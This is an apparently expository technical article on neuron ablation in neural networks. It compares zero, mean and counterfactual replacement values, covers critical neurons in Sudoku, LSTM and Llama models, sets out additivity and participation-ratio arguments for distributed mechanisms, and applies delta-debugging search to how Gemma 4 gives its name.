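In the oldest comparison here, Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that fixing a unit of an image classifier at its average activation over the training or test set did more damage than fixing it at zero, so they used zero in all their ablation experiments. This is the reverse of the result in the two-class example. Their networks used ReLU, which may explain the difference. If a unit outputs 10 on one class in ten and 0 on the others, zeroing it affects only the inputs of that one class. Mean ablation fixes it at 1, which also adds false evidence for that class to the other nine tenths of the inputs. Mean-ablating many such units together adds false evidence for many classes to every input.

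Pochinkov and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2024. They studied neurons inside attention blocks, meaning the individual numbers in the vectors that attention heads produce. They avoided MLP neurons because, they said, the activation function in an MLP block favours positive values, which makes the analysis harder. In three language models and one image model, they selected neurons at random, 10% at a time, until none were left, and fixed them at zero, at the mean, at values from random or generated inputs, or at the "peak". The peak is the neuron's most common activation, which they found by sorting its activations into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest one.

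Ablating half of these neurons reduced the language model Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero-ablation. Resampling reduced it to between 18% and 27%. In the image model, the results for zero, mean and peak ablation were within a percentage point of each other. No method was best in every test. With 90% of neurons ablated in a third model, RoBERTa, accuracy was 11.2% with zero-ablation and 6.4% with peak ablation.

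Zero-ablation and mean ablation performed similarly, as the split predicts, since most of these attention neurons had activations centred on zero. Resampling does badly partly because, for a neuron centred on zero, replacing the activation with an independent value from the same distribution produces a mean squared change of $2\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for zeroing. Many of the replacement values here came from random characters and random pixels, which must have made it worse. Many MLP neurons are not centred on zero, so the agreement between zero-ablation and mean ablation may not extend to them. However, a ReLU neuron that is off most of the time has its peak exactly at zero, so peak ablation and zero-ablation are the same for that neuron.

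Three studies from 2026 compare the methods on MLP neurons. Li and Subramani (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated every neuron's importance from gradients and kept the top 10%. They then ablated together all the neurons that made the top 10% on at least half of the examples, and measured the drop in accuracy on 200 new examples. In Gemma-2-2B, these sets averaged 2,242 neurons, about 1% of the total. For mean ablation, they used a separate average for each token position, computed over versions of the prompts altered to change the answer.

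Across 180 combinations of model, ablated set and test task, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.86 with one way of estimating importance and 0.80 with the other. The correlations rose to between 0.91 and 0.98 when Li and Subramani used much smaller sets, limited to neurons that ranked in the top 10% on at least 75% or 85% of examples. Their main conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation, but individual results differed noticeably, and a correlation of 0.80 leaves about a third of the variation in one set of drops unexplained by the other. In one version of Llama-3.2-3B, ablating a task's own neurons removed 49% of the original accuracy under zero ablation and 36% under mean ablation, after subtracting the damage from ablating an equal number of random neurons.

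Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, objected to zeroing on the ground that zero can lie outside the range of natural activations and cause damage unrelated to the neuron's function. They preferred counterfactual ablation and ran the other two methods as a check, on the model Qwen2.5-32B. They took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest estimated importance for one task, ablated them together, and tested the model on other tasks. The drops in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind, in percentage points, were:

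| Kind of task | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Setting activations to zero did more damage than setting them to the mean for two kinds of task and less for the other two, so zeroing isn't consistently more harmful, despite the objection to it. Under all three methods, the neurons mattered more to tasks of their own kind than to other tasks, which was the finding Han and colleagues wanted to check. Counterfactual ablation did two to four times as much damage as the more harmful of the other two methods. Han and colleagues attribute this to the method actively misleading the model, which is also how it brought the two-class example down to 0%. A threshold that suits one method may therefore be far too strict or too lenient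 for another.

In the remaining study, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) chose zero because it gave steadier results. They trained 54 reward models, which developers use in training chat models to score responses by how much people would prefer them. They then ablated the top 10% of neurons by average activation. Across 18 combinations of model and training objective, the variance they reported for accuracy after ablation ranged from 0.06 to 4.63 when they set activations to zero and from 3.27 to 42.69 when they set them to the mean.

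That steadiness is weak evidence that zero isolates a neuron's function better. A reward model that chooses between two responses scores 50% by guessing, and in half of the 18 combinations, accuracy after zeroing was within three points of 50%. Networks reduced to guessing all score about the same. Tanwar and Atanasova also selected neurons for their high average activation, which are the ones where zeroing removes the most besides the signal. The results under mean ablation are also odd, ranging from 6.7% to 79.4%. An accuracy of 6.7% means that the model still distinguishes the two responses but usually scores the wrong one higher.

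None of the neuron experiments since 2024 ablated one neuron at a time, and average activations matter more when neurons are ablated as a group. Suppose 100 neurons each have an average activation of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, vary independently, and feed the same later neuron with weight 1. Zeroing one of them removes an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 from the later neuron's input. Zeroing all 100 removes an average of 10 but a standard deviation of only 5, because independent variations partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of neurons. The averages would cancel too if the weights had mixed signs. Where they don't cancel, group experiments make the choice between zero and the mean look more important than it is for a single-neuron sweep.

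### Large costs and small costs

When zeroing a neuron badly damages a behaviour, the behaviour may depend on the neuron's signal, meaning how its activation varies across inputs. It may instead depend only on the constant amount the neuron usually contributes, or the zero may have pushed later layers into a state that never occurred in training. To test whether the signal is needed, the experimenter can hold the neuron at its mean and at other values from its normal range. If the behaviour survives at one of these values, the network can do without the signal on those inputs, even though the neuron still counts as critical under zero-ablation. Studying what the neuron detects would then do little to explain the behaviour. If the behaviour breaks at every constant, the signal is necessary.

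This follow-up takes little compute because it covers only the neurons above the threshold. If ten neurons in Gemma-2-2B exceed it, trying 20 values for each on 100 prompts takes 20,000 forward passes, compared with 24 million for the sweep. Neurons below the threshold don't need it, since the best constant can't degrade performance more than zero did on the same inputs and measure.

If setting a neuron to zero does little harm, the objection about unusual states doesn't apply. One constant at which the behaviour survives is enough to show that the network can work without the neuron's signal, even if that constant is an unnatural value. But other methods may still do more harm. Morcos and colleagues found the mean more harmful than zero, and a counterfactual value can do harm that no constant does. Even if a sweep with zeros finds no critical neuron, a sweep with counterfactual values might.

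The increase in loss can also be small because of which inputs are in the test set. In the two-class example, suppose the correct class is B for every test input. Zeroing the neuron makes the classifier answer B with near certainty, so the loss falls from 0.474 to 0.007 nats and the only neuron in the network appears to be slightly harmful. Testing on equal numbers of inputs from each class prevents this.

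A more common problem is that the neuron was already at or near zero, so ablating it changes little or nothing. If a neuron outputs 4 on one input in 100 and 0 on the rest, ablating it has no effect on the other 99, though it may matter on the rare input where it is active. Recording each neuron's original activation beside the effect of ablating it identifies these cases. If the behaviour survives when a neuron goes from 5 to 0, the network can produce that behaviour without the neuron's activation, but ablating a neuron that was already at 0 doesn't test whether the network needs it.

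## When does ablating one neuron break a behaviour?

A sweep that finds no critical neurons is informative only if it would have detected any that existed. Some trained networks have neurons whose ablation breaks a behaviour. A transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles is a recent and unusually clear example.

### Neurons that detect a forced move

A Sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid in which every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit once. If an empty cell's row, column and box together already contain eight of the nine digits, only one digit can go there. Players call such a cell a naked single.

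In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on sequences of moves that solve 2.7 million puzzles. Apart from a few markers, each token is one placement, such as "row 3, column 5, digit 9", so at every step the model chooses a cell and a digit together. It solves 97.5% of unseen puzzles.

They then searched the 3,456 neurons of the last MLP block. For each neuron and cell, they took the neuron's average activation when the cell had one candidate digit left and subtracted its highest average for any other number of candidates. The difference was near zero for most neuron-cell pairs, but 91 neurons each had a difference above 3 for one cell. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and 10 have two.

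These neurons determine which cell the model fills, not which digit it places there. Before the last MLP block runs, the correct digit already ranks first among the nine for its cell in 98.77% of cases. Each neuron then raises the logits of all nine placements in its cell by nearly the same amount and hardly affects other cells, so the model fills that cell with the digit that already ranked first.

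To test this, Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 1,000 held-out board states, each with two naked singles. They ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill, and measured both cells in the same forward pass. In the chosen cell, the correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 on average and its probability fell by 0.59. In the other cell, the correct digit's logit rose by 0.66. The gap between the two cells shifted by about 12 logits, which multiplies the odds against the chosen cell by more than 100,000. The other cell is a good control because filling it is the same kind of move on the same board, so damage to the model's general ability to play would have lowered both logits.

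This study used mean ablation instead of setting the neurons to zero. The two are nearly the same for a neuron that is rarely active, and any given cell is a naked single less than 3% of the time.

Some of the ablations also zeroed two neurons. The paper does not report how many of the 1,000 states involved the ten cells with a pair of neurons, but if the states were spread evenly over the grid, about 877 ablations zeroed one neuron and 123 zeroed two. The standard error of the logit drop was 0.084, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 logits across states. Most drops must therefore have been large, including most of those from ablating a single neuron.

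Ablating the neuron breaks a narrow behaviour. The model fills the other forced cell instead, which is also a correct move, and the experiment did not measure whether it still finishes the puzzle. A sweep averaged over ordinary moves could easily miss these neurons, because a 0.59 drop in probability on one move in 81 gives an average drop of only 0.007.

### Number units in an older language model

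The Sudoku neurons were found by searching activations for candidates and then ablating those candidates. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) instead found critical neurons by ablating every neuron, one at a time.

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a type of recurrent network that was common in language modelling before transformers. Each of its neurons keeps a stored value $C_t$, which three gates control:

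$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t, \qquad a_t = o_t \tanh(C_t).$$

The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1, $\tilde{C}_t$ is a candidate for the new value, and $a_t$ is the activation. When $f_t$ is 1 and $i_t$ is 0, the neuron keeps its stored value from one word to the next.

The model had 1,300 of these neurons and had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. Lakretz and colleagues tested it on sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where the verb must agree with "boys", not "car". They set each neuron's activation to zero in turn and counted how often the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

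Ablating either of two neurons had an unusually large effect. Ablating neuron 776 lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0%, about chance, when the subject was plural and the noun between it and the verb was singular. Ablating neuron 988 lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2% when the subject was singular and the noun in between was plural. The activations showed that each neuron stores the subject's number, keeps it unchanged while the model reads the intervening words, and releases it at the verb.

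The same network has critical neurons for subject-verb agreement only when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. No single ablation did much harm to agreement in easier sentences such as "the boy probably greets the guy". Ten other neurons in the same layer encode whether the most recent noun is singular or plural, which is enough when that noun is the subject. Ablating all ten together did impair agreement in these easier sentences.

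The choice of sentences also affected which neurons appeared critical. On a set of sentences from real text, ablating neuron 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but ablating neuron 988 had no comparable effect. A sweep that used only those sentences would have missed neuron 988.

The main findings held in versions of the model trained from different random starting points and with different settings. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, found the same pattern in an Italian model, for grammatical gender as well as number. They also predicted that a network with so few neurons for holding a number over a distance would struggle to hold two numbers at once, as in "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers". In tests of this kind, the model handled the outer verb ("know")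 but did worse than chance on the inner one ("watches"). People also found the inner verb harder, but stayed above chance. The successful prediction supports the account of what the neurons do, whereas the ablations alone show only that the network needs them.

### A single weight that ruins a language model

The most extreme case involves a single weight rather than a whole neuron. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) zeroed one of the roughly seven billion weights in Meta's Llama-7B. Average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is the exponential of the average loss, rose from 5.67 to 1,211, so the loss rose by 5.4 nats per token. Zeroing 7,000 other very large weights together lowered average accuracy by less than a percentage point.

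This "super weight" is one entry in the output vector $v_i$ of a neuron in an early MLP block. The neuron's activation is large, and multiplying it by the weight produces a huge value in one coordinate of the residual stream, which persists through the later layers. Yu and colleagues ablated only the weight, but ablating the whole neuron would also remove that value, so it should do about as much damage.

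Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced what such a neuron does in Llama-2-7B. Neuron 7890 in an early layer activates strongly on the first token of a text, and most of its output goes to a few coordinates, including number 2533. The super weight that Yu and colleagues list for that model connects this same neuron and coordinate. The resulting spike leads later attention heads to put much of their attention on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing the first MLP block's whole output at that token prevents attention sinks from forming in Llama 3 8B.

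The neuron thus seems to maintain a condition that attention relies on regardless of the text's subject. But the spike is only part of the explanation. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the spike, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, reproduced the collapse in five models. They zeroed a single weight only in Mistral-7B, where accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 80.3% to 25.6%. In the other four models, they zeroed two to six weights together. They also argue that the phenomenon is not universal, because zeroing the two largest weights in each of five further models changed almost nothing. This is weak evidence that those models have no super weights, because Yu and colleagues had already found that the critical weight need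 not be the largest. Yu and colleagues locate it by looking for spikes in the activations.

### Specific damage and general damage

Suppose an experimenter ablates each neuron of Llama-7B in turn on the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and finds that ablating the super weight's neuron destroys the answer. The neuron is critical for this behaviour, but ablating it would probably also ruin nearly everything else the model does, so the result doesn't show that the neuron stores facts about landmarks. As a control, the experimenter can measure an unrelated task with the same neuron ablated. If only the original behaviour breaks, the neuron is specific to it, at least compared with that other task. If both break, the damage is general.

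| What was ablated | Behaviour tested | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku neuron or pair | Chosen forced cell: logit down 11.4 | Other forced cell: logit up 0.66 |
| LSTM neuron 776 | Plural subject, singular noun between: 92.0% to 48.0% | Singular subject, plural noun between: down less than 10 points from 87.2% |
| LSTM neuron 988 | Singular subject, plural noun between: 87.2% to 54.2% | Plural subject, singular noun between: down less than 10 points from 92.0% |
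| One weight in Llama-7B | Science questions: 75.3% to 39.6% | Everyday physical reasoning, with two choices: 78.7% to 59.9% |

The comparison task has to be about as difficult as the original one, because a network with general damage may still do well on an easy task. The easy sentences in the LSTM study are a weak comparison for this reason, but the study also tested two hard kinds of sentence. Ablating neuron 776 affects one kind and ablating neuron 988 affects the other, so a difference in difficulty can't explain both results.

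A damaged network can also pass the comparison by accident. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads another network's activations, cut down to its ten most important neurons. Removing neuron 44 reduced its correct detections of one class from 250 out of 289 to 10, while it still detected all 68 cases of the other class. A classifier that gives nearly every input the second label can produce the same result, so the perfect score on the second class doesn't show that the probe can still tell the classes apart.

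The LSTM's accuracy on easy sentences helps to rule out the possibility that ablating neuron 776 merely made the model favour singular verbs everywhere, since accuracy should then have fallen on easy sentences with plural subjects too. In the Sudoku model, the other cell's logit is a better control than its probability, which rises automatically when the probability of its main competitor falls.

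A neuron whose ablation causes general damage is still necessary for the behaviour, so the experimenter can't leave it out and report that no single neuron is necessary. The experimenter should include it in the results, along with how much ablating it reduces performance on the unrelated task.

### A known critical neuron as a positive control

Before trusting a negative result, the experimenter should run the same pipeline on a network or behaviour with a known critical neuron. This is a positive control. The sweep should find the neuron without any hint of where it is, using the same code, type of measure and threshold as the main experiment. Three networks would serve:

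- The two-neuron network worked out by hand earlier, for which the correct costs are 0.5 and 0.125 when ties go to the first position. This checks the loop, the signs and the tie rule in seconds.
- The LSTM, where neurons 776 and 988 should come out on top for the hard sentences. This checks a full sweep of a trained language model, although the code that sets activations to zero will differ from the code for a transformer.
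- The Sudoku transformer, whose trained weights are public. Its critical neurons are in an MLP block, so it tests the same site as a sweep of a transformer language model. The experimenter should choose one of the 71 cells with a single neuron and use boards on which that cell is a naked single.

A positive control can also reveal a bad threshold. Ablating the two LSTM neurons separately lowers accuracy on their hardest sentences by 44 and 33 percentage points, so a threshold of 50 points would label neither critical, even though each ablation leaves the model close to chance. Running the Sudoku control again on unselected boards would show how much averaging over irrelevant inputs shrinks the measured effect.

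If the model under study has a super weight, that weight's neuron can also be used to check the sweep. The experimenter can first confirm that ablating the neuron at every position reproduces the collapse, then see whether the sweep ranks it near the top. In Llama-2-7B, a sweep that ablates only the last position should miss this neuron, because it responds to the first token.

That check is easy to pass, since a rise of several nats per token would be obvious even with a noisy measure or a threshold set much too high. Neuron 988 is a more demanding control. A pipeline that finds the super weight's neuron but misses neuron 988 can detect the collapse of a whole model but could still overlook a neuron that one behaviour depends on.

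## Why does finding no critical neuron indicate a distributed mechanism?

If ablating a group of neurons together breaks a behaviour but ablating any one of them alone does not, the behaviour depends on at least two of them. A single-neuron sweep tests only the individual ablations, so the experimenter must also ablate the whole group at once.

### The argument

Let $G$ be the set of neurons in the sweep. Fix the inputs, the measure and the threshold, and call a subset of $G$ a breaking set if zeroing all its members in the same forward pass breaks the behaviour. The argument is:

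1. Ablating all of $G$ breaks the behaviour.
2. Ablating any single member of $G$ does not.
3. Therefore at least one breaking set exists, and every breaking set has two or more members.

$G$ is itself a breaking set. The empty set is not, because ablating no neurons changes nothing. No single neuron is a breaking set either, since each was ablated alone in the sweep and none broke the behavior. The smallest breaking set therefore contains at least two neurons.

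We can discard neurons from $G$ one at a time, as long as ablating the remaining set still breaks the behaviour. When no more can be discarded, the set still has at least two neurons, because no single neuron is critical. Ablating all of them breaks the behaviour, but the behaviour survives if any one of them is left intact. Each neuron in the set therefore contributes to the behaviour, though none is necessary.

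The argument can't guarantee that the mechanism involves more than two neurons, because both premises hold for the "Nobel Peace" circuit with twin neurons as well as for the version with a hundred weak neurons. The argument also concerns only the number of neurons, so a mechanism spread over many of them may still lie along a single direction.

Both premises must concern the same behaviour. If a neuron counts as critical when ablating it brings accuracy below 50%, the group ablation must also bring accuracy below 50%, on the same inputs and with the same replacement value. The sweep must also have ablated every neuron in $G$, rather than using gradients to estimate the effects of some of them.

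### Why the whole group has to be ablated

Suppose an experimenter zero-ablates each of the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time, on the prompt "The Colosseum is in", and no ablation impairs the model's prediction by more than the threshold. Many of these neurons may jointly produce "Rome". But the sweep would give the same result if "Rome" came from an attention head, or from another layer with its own critical neuron, and the ablated neurons played no part.

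Zeroing the whole layer helps separate the two cases. If the network still outputs "Rome", it can do so without this layer, and the negative sweep is no evidence of a distributed mechanism there. This test takes one extra forward pass per prompt, compared with 14,336 for the sweep, so there is little reason to omit it.

In a plain network with no connections that skip layers, all information about the input passes through each hidden layer. We therefore know in advance that zeroing an entire hidden layer will make the output the same for every input, which reduces accuracy on a balanced test to chance. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past every MLP block, and the attention blocks do their own computation. Zeroing each MLP neuron in turn and finding none critical therefore doesn't show whether the behaviour needs any MLP neurons at all.

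Ablating the group can also break the behaviour by causing general damage, since zeroing thousands of neurons removes all their average contributions together. The conclusion about breaking sets would still be true, but it wouldn't describe a mechanism for naming cities. To check for general damage, the experimenter can hold the group at its mean and test an unrelated task, as for a single critical neuron, and can also zero random groups of the same size elsewhere.

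### What additivity adds

To get from "at least two" to "many", the experimenter needs to know how the costs combine. Let $C(S)$ be the cost of ablating a set $S$ jointly, and $c_i$ the cost of ablating neuron $i$ alone. The costs are additive if

$$C(S) = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

for every subset $S$ of the group.

Suppose that removing the group costs 10 logits and no single neuron costs more than 0.1. If $k$ neurons have a positive cost, then

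$$10 = \sum_{i \in G} c_i \le 0.1\,k ,$$

so $k$ is at least 100. In general, $k \ge C(G)/c_{\max}$, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest single cost. Neurons with negative costs don't weaken the bound, since the others then have to supply more than 10 logits between them. The same reasoning limits the size of a breaking set. If the behaviour breaks after a loss of 4 logits, every breaking set has at least 40 members.

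The true number of neurons may be far higher than this lower bound. A loss of 0.002 logits from each of 5,000 neurons also adds up to 10 logits.

Without additivity, the guaranteed minimum returns to two neurons. Ablating either twin in the "Nobel Peace" circuit alone has no effect, while ablating both removes the whole behaviour. Backup neurons, which take over when others are missing, are the main exception to additivity. The bound fails only when the joint effect of ablation is greater than the sum of the individual effects. When the joint effect is smaller than the sum, the individual effects add up to more than 10 logits and the conclusion still holds.

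The experimenter can test this with data already collected. If the drops from ablating each neuron alone add up to 3 logits and ablating them all together causes a drop of 10, interactions account for the other 7, and the figure of 100 neurons has no support. Repeating the comparison on random subgroups of different sizes can reveal opposite errors that cancel in the total for the whole group.

Ablation effects may also add on one scale but not on another. Suppose a hundred neurons in a two-class network each add 0.1 logits to the correct answer's lead, for a total lead of 10. Ablating one neuron raises the loss by only about 0.0000048 nats, because the network is still almost certain of the answer. Ablating all hundred raises it by 0.693 nats. Dividing the joint effect by the largest single effect then gives a supposed minimum of about 145,000 neurons, though the network has only a hundred.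 On the logit scale, the same division gives exactly 100.

### Measuring how evenly the effects are spread

The threshold turns thousands of measured costs into a yes or a no. A graded alternative is the participation ratio, which Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, apply to ablation effects as well as to weights. For $n$ neurons with effects $a_1, \dots, a_n$, none negative and at least one above zero, it is

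$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{n \sum_j a_j^2} .$$

It equals 1 when all the effects are equal and $1/n$ when a single neuron has all of it. Multiplying it by $n$ gives an effective number of neurons. For four neurons whose effects add up to 4:

| Effects | Square of the sum | $n$ times the sum of squares | Participation ratio | Effective neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
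| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 16 | 32 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 16 | 40 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 64 | 0.25 | 1 |

The effective number is at least the additive bound (the sum of the effects divided by the largest effect) and at most the number of neurons with any effect. In the row with effects 3 and 1, these limits are 1.33 and 2.

The participation ratio depends only on how the effects compare with each other, so it can't replace the threshold entirely. Four effects of 0.001 logits give a ratio of 1, and so do four effects of 10 logits, although every neuron may be critical in the second case. A group that plays no part in the behaviour can also have quite a high ratio. If the true effects are all zero and the measured ones are normally distributed noise, the ratio of their absolute values is about $2/\pi$, or 0.64. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports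 the largest single-neuron effect and the effect of ablating the whole group.

### One algorithm in two networks

Sager and colleagues came close to a controlled test of all this by changing how many neurons carry a computation while keeping the task and the architecture fixed. The task is addition modulo 31, in which 20 + 15 gives 4. The network has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and trains on 60% of the 961 pairs of numbers, with the rest used for testing. These networks "grok", meaning they fit the training pairs early but begin to answer new pairs correctly only hundreds of epochs later.

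Training also includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight towards zero. A neuron stays in use if its gradient is strong enough to counteract this decay. Under the standard training method, gradients differ widely between neurons, and about 84 of the 256 in the first hidden layer end up with almost no connection to the next layer. Sager and colleagues then retrained the network from the same starting weights, but at every step they rescaled each first-layer neuron's gradient to the layer's average size without changing its direction. This time, no neuron ended up nearly unused.

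Both networks appear to have learned the same method. They represent each number as an angle at several frequencies and add the angles, so that the logit of a candidate answer $c$ is roughly a sum of terms

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k (a+b-c)}{31}\right)$$

over frequencies $k$, each of which peaks at the correct $c$. Sager and colleagues fitted this function to each network's logits on the training pairs, and the fitted function alone answered every test pair correctly in both cases. They also looked for signs of a known alternative method and found none. The match is not perfect. The function explains 57% of the variation in the standard network's logits and 42% in the other's, and the equalised network relies on more frequencies. Keeping only the six strongest leaves accuracy at 86% in the standard network and 69% in the equalised one.

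The two networks differ much more in how they spread the work. The table gives four ways of counting neurons in the first hidden layer, each averaged over several training runs:

| Count | Standard | Equalised |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons, from the sizes of outgoing weights | 154 | 254 |
| Effective neurons, from single ablations | 108 | 205 |
| Targeted deletions before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
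| Neurons left after pruning to 95% accuracy | 70 | 155 |

The figures of 154 and 254 come from the weights, without ablation. For the ablation counts, Sager and colleagues removed each neuron in turn, recorded the absolute value of the average change in the correct answer's logit, and computed the participation ratio of these values. The result was 0.42 for the standard network and 0.80 for the equalised one. Multiplying these by 256 gives the 108 and 205 in the table.

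The targeted deletions used a greedy search, which at each step tries every remaining neuron and deletes the one whose removal lowers test accuracy most. The first step is a single-neuron sweep. The standard network takes 23 deletions on average to fall below 50% accuracy, so a sweep with that threshold should find no critical neuron in either the standard or the equalised network. Zeroing the whole layer would break both, because neither has a bypass. Both networks therefore satisfy the premises, and the argument leads to the same conclusion for each, that at least two neurons are involved. Yet the number of deletions each can tolerate differs by a factor of 2.6.

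The equalised network starts with slightly lower accuracy, 97.6% against 99.8%, so it had less accuracy to lose before crossing the accuracy threshold, yet it took more deletions to cross it. Its robustness doesn't seem to come from the new gradients themselves. Sager and colleagues also trained networks with ordinary gradients and forced the outgoing weights to be nearly equal in size. These took 69 greedy deletions, compared with 67 for equalised networks in the same experiment.

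Random deletions give the same ordering, though a smaller gap. Averaged over deleting between none and 80% of the layer, accuracy is 67% in the standard network and 77% in the equalised one. An additive model predicts the direction. If the correct answer's score is a sum of contributions and each neuron disappears with probability $\rho$, the typical variation in the score, as a fraction of its average, is

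$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\mathrm{PR}}} .$$

With half the neurons gone, this is 9.6% for 108 effective neurons and 7.0% for 205.

The last row of the table instead shows how few neurons can do the job, found by a search that deletes the least useful neuron at each step. This number need not follow the participation ratio. With AdamW, another variant of the training method, the outgoing weights had a ratio of 0.93, yet the network could be cut to 77 neurons, close to the standard network's 70. An even spread of weights makes a network hard to break by deleting a few neurons, but many of its neurons may still be dispensable.

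Zero-ablation can also make irrelevant neurons look critical, as it did in the networks trained with AdamW. In those networks, between 20 and 50 neurons became active on every input and added the same constant to all 31 logits. Such a constant doesn't affect the softmax output, and replacing these neurons with their mean activations changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Zeroing one of them still changed the correct answer's logit by a large amount, so a few irrelevant neurons dominated the participation ratio, which fell as low as 0.02. Measuring the correct logit minus a competing one would avoid this, because the constant cancels.

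It is unclear how far the numbers extend beyond a small network that does addition, but the underlying cause is not specific to that network. In a language model with 30 million parameters, Sager and colleagues cut the share of nearly unused MLP neurons from 24% to 1.3% by balancing weight decay against each neuron's gradient.

### How Gemma 4 gives its name

The argument is harder to apply to a language model, where nobody knows the algorithm in advance. For example, *Finding Bard Inside Google's Gemma 4*, a post self-published by the company DEJAN, examines one prompt on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open Google model with 35 layers. When asked "What is your name?", the model answers "My name is Gemma 4." DEJAN counted this behaviour as broken when "Gemma" disappeared from the answer.

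DEJAN first zeroed whole components, one at a time. These were each layer's attention block, each layer's MLP block and each entire layer, for a total of 105 runs. The model still gave its name in most runs, but not when DEJAN zeroed the MLP block in layer 5, 6, 8, 13, 15 or 23. Without layer 5's MLP, the model replied that it was an AI with no personal name.

Layer 5's MLP has 6,144 neurons. DEJAN zeroed each one separately, and no ablation changed the answer, though whether the text changes is a weak measure of damage. Both premises hold when $G$ is the whole block, so every breaking set in the block has at least two neurons.

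DEJAN went further and concluded that thousands of quiet neurons store the name redundantly. Part of its evidence was that zeroing the 1,000 neurons with the highest peak activations during the answer, about a sixth of the layer, left the output identical to the last byte. This shows that high activation is a poor guide to which neurons the answer needs. If ablating extra neurons never repairs a broken answer, it also shows that any set of neurons whose ablation breaks the answer must include at least one of the 5,144 quieter neurons. The test doesn't show how many of those are involved.

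There are also reasons to doubt that layer 5 stores the name. When Li and Janson zeroed a typical component of GPT-2-small, most of the damage came from using zero as the replacement value, and DEJAN did not report a run with layer 5's block held at its mean. DEJAN's model still wrote fluent, sensible sentences, which counts against a general collapse. But it would be odd for the six layers to hold redundant copies of the name, because the other five should still supply it when one is lost. The layers may instead be stages of one computation, which DEJAN lists as an open question. A gradient estimate across all layers placed the largest contributors to the answer in layers 8 to 34.

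DEJAN also didn't record how much each ablation lowered the logit of "Gemma". If it had, we could compare the sum of the 6,144 decreases with the decrease from zeroing the block, and the additive bound might apply. It recorded only the text of the answers, so the bound can't be calculated.

### Searching for a smaller breaking set

DEJAN instead looked directly for a smaller breaking set, using the ddmin (minimizing delta debugging) algorithm. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000) designed it for software testing in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*. Given a file that crashes a program, ddmin finds a shorter file that still crashes it. In one case, it shortened a compiler-crashing program from 755 characters to 77.

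For neurons, the starting point is a set whose ablation is known to break the behaviour, and each test consists of ablating a candidate set and checking the answer. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the current set into two parts of about equal size.
2. Ablate each part alone. If one of them breaks the behaviour, keep that part, discard the rest and go back to step 1.
3. If no part does, ablate everything except one part, for each part in turn. If the behaviour still breaks, discard the part left out and repeat from step 2 with the remaining parts.
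4. If that fails as well, split the set into twice as many parts, or into single neurons if there are too few for that, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when every part is a single neuron and leaving out any one of them restores the behaviour.

An eight-element example from Hildebrandt and Zeller carries over directly to neurons. Suppose the behaviour breaks only when neurons 1, 7 and 8 are all ablated. Ablating either half, 1–4 or 5–8, doesn't break it, and neither does ablating any quarter. Ablating all but neurons 3 and 4 does break it, so the search drops those two, then drops 5 and 6 in the same way. Among the remaining neurons 1, 2, 7 and 8, no single neuron and no pair tested is enough, but ablating all but neuron 2 still breaks the behaviour. The search ends at 1, 7 and 8 after fewer than 20 tests, while trying every smaller subset of the eight would take over 250.

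The number of tests the search needs depends heavily on the cause. Hildebrandt and Zeller show that a search over $n$ elements takes at most $n^2 + 3n$ tests, and at most $2\log_2 n$ if one element causes the failure regardless of what else is present. For 6,144 neurons, these limits are about 38 million and 25. When DEJAN planted an artificial cause made of three neurons, the search found it in 129 tests. On the real model, the search stopped at 680 neurons (11.1% of the layer) after 77,250 tests and 255 successful reductions. With those 680 ablated, the model answered "My name is Large Language Model."

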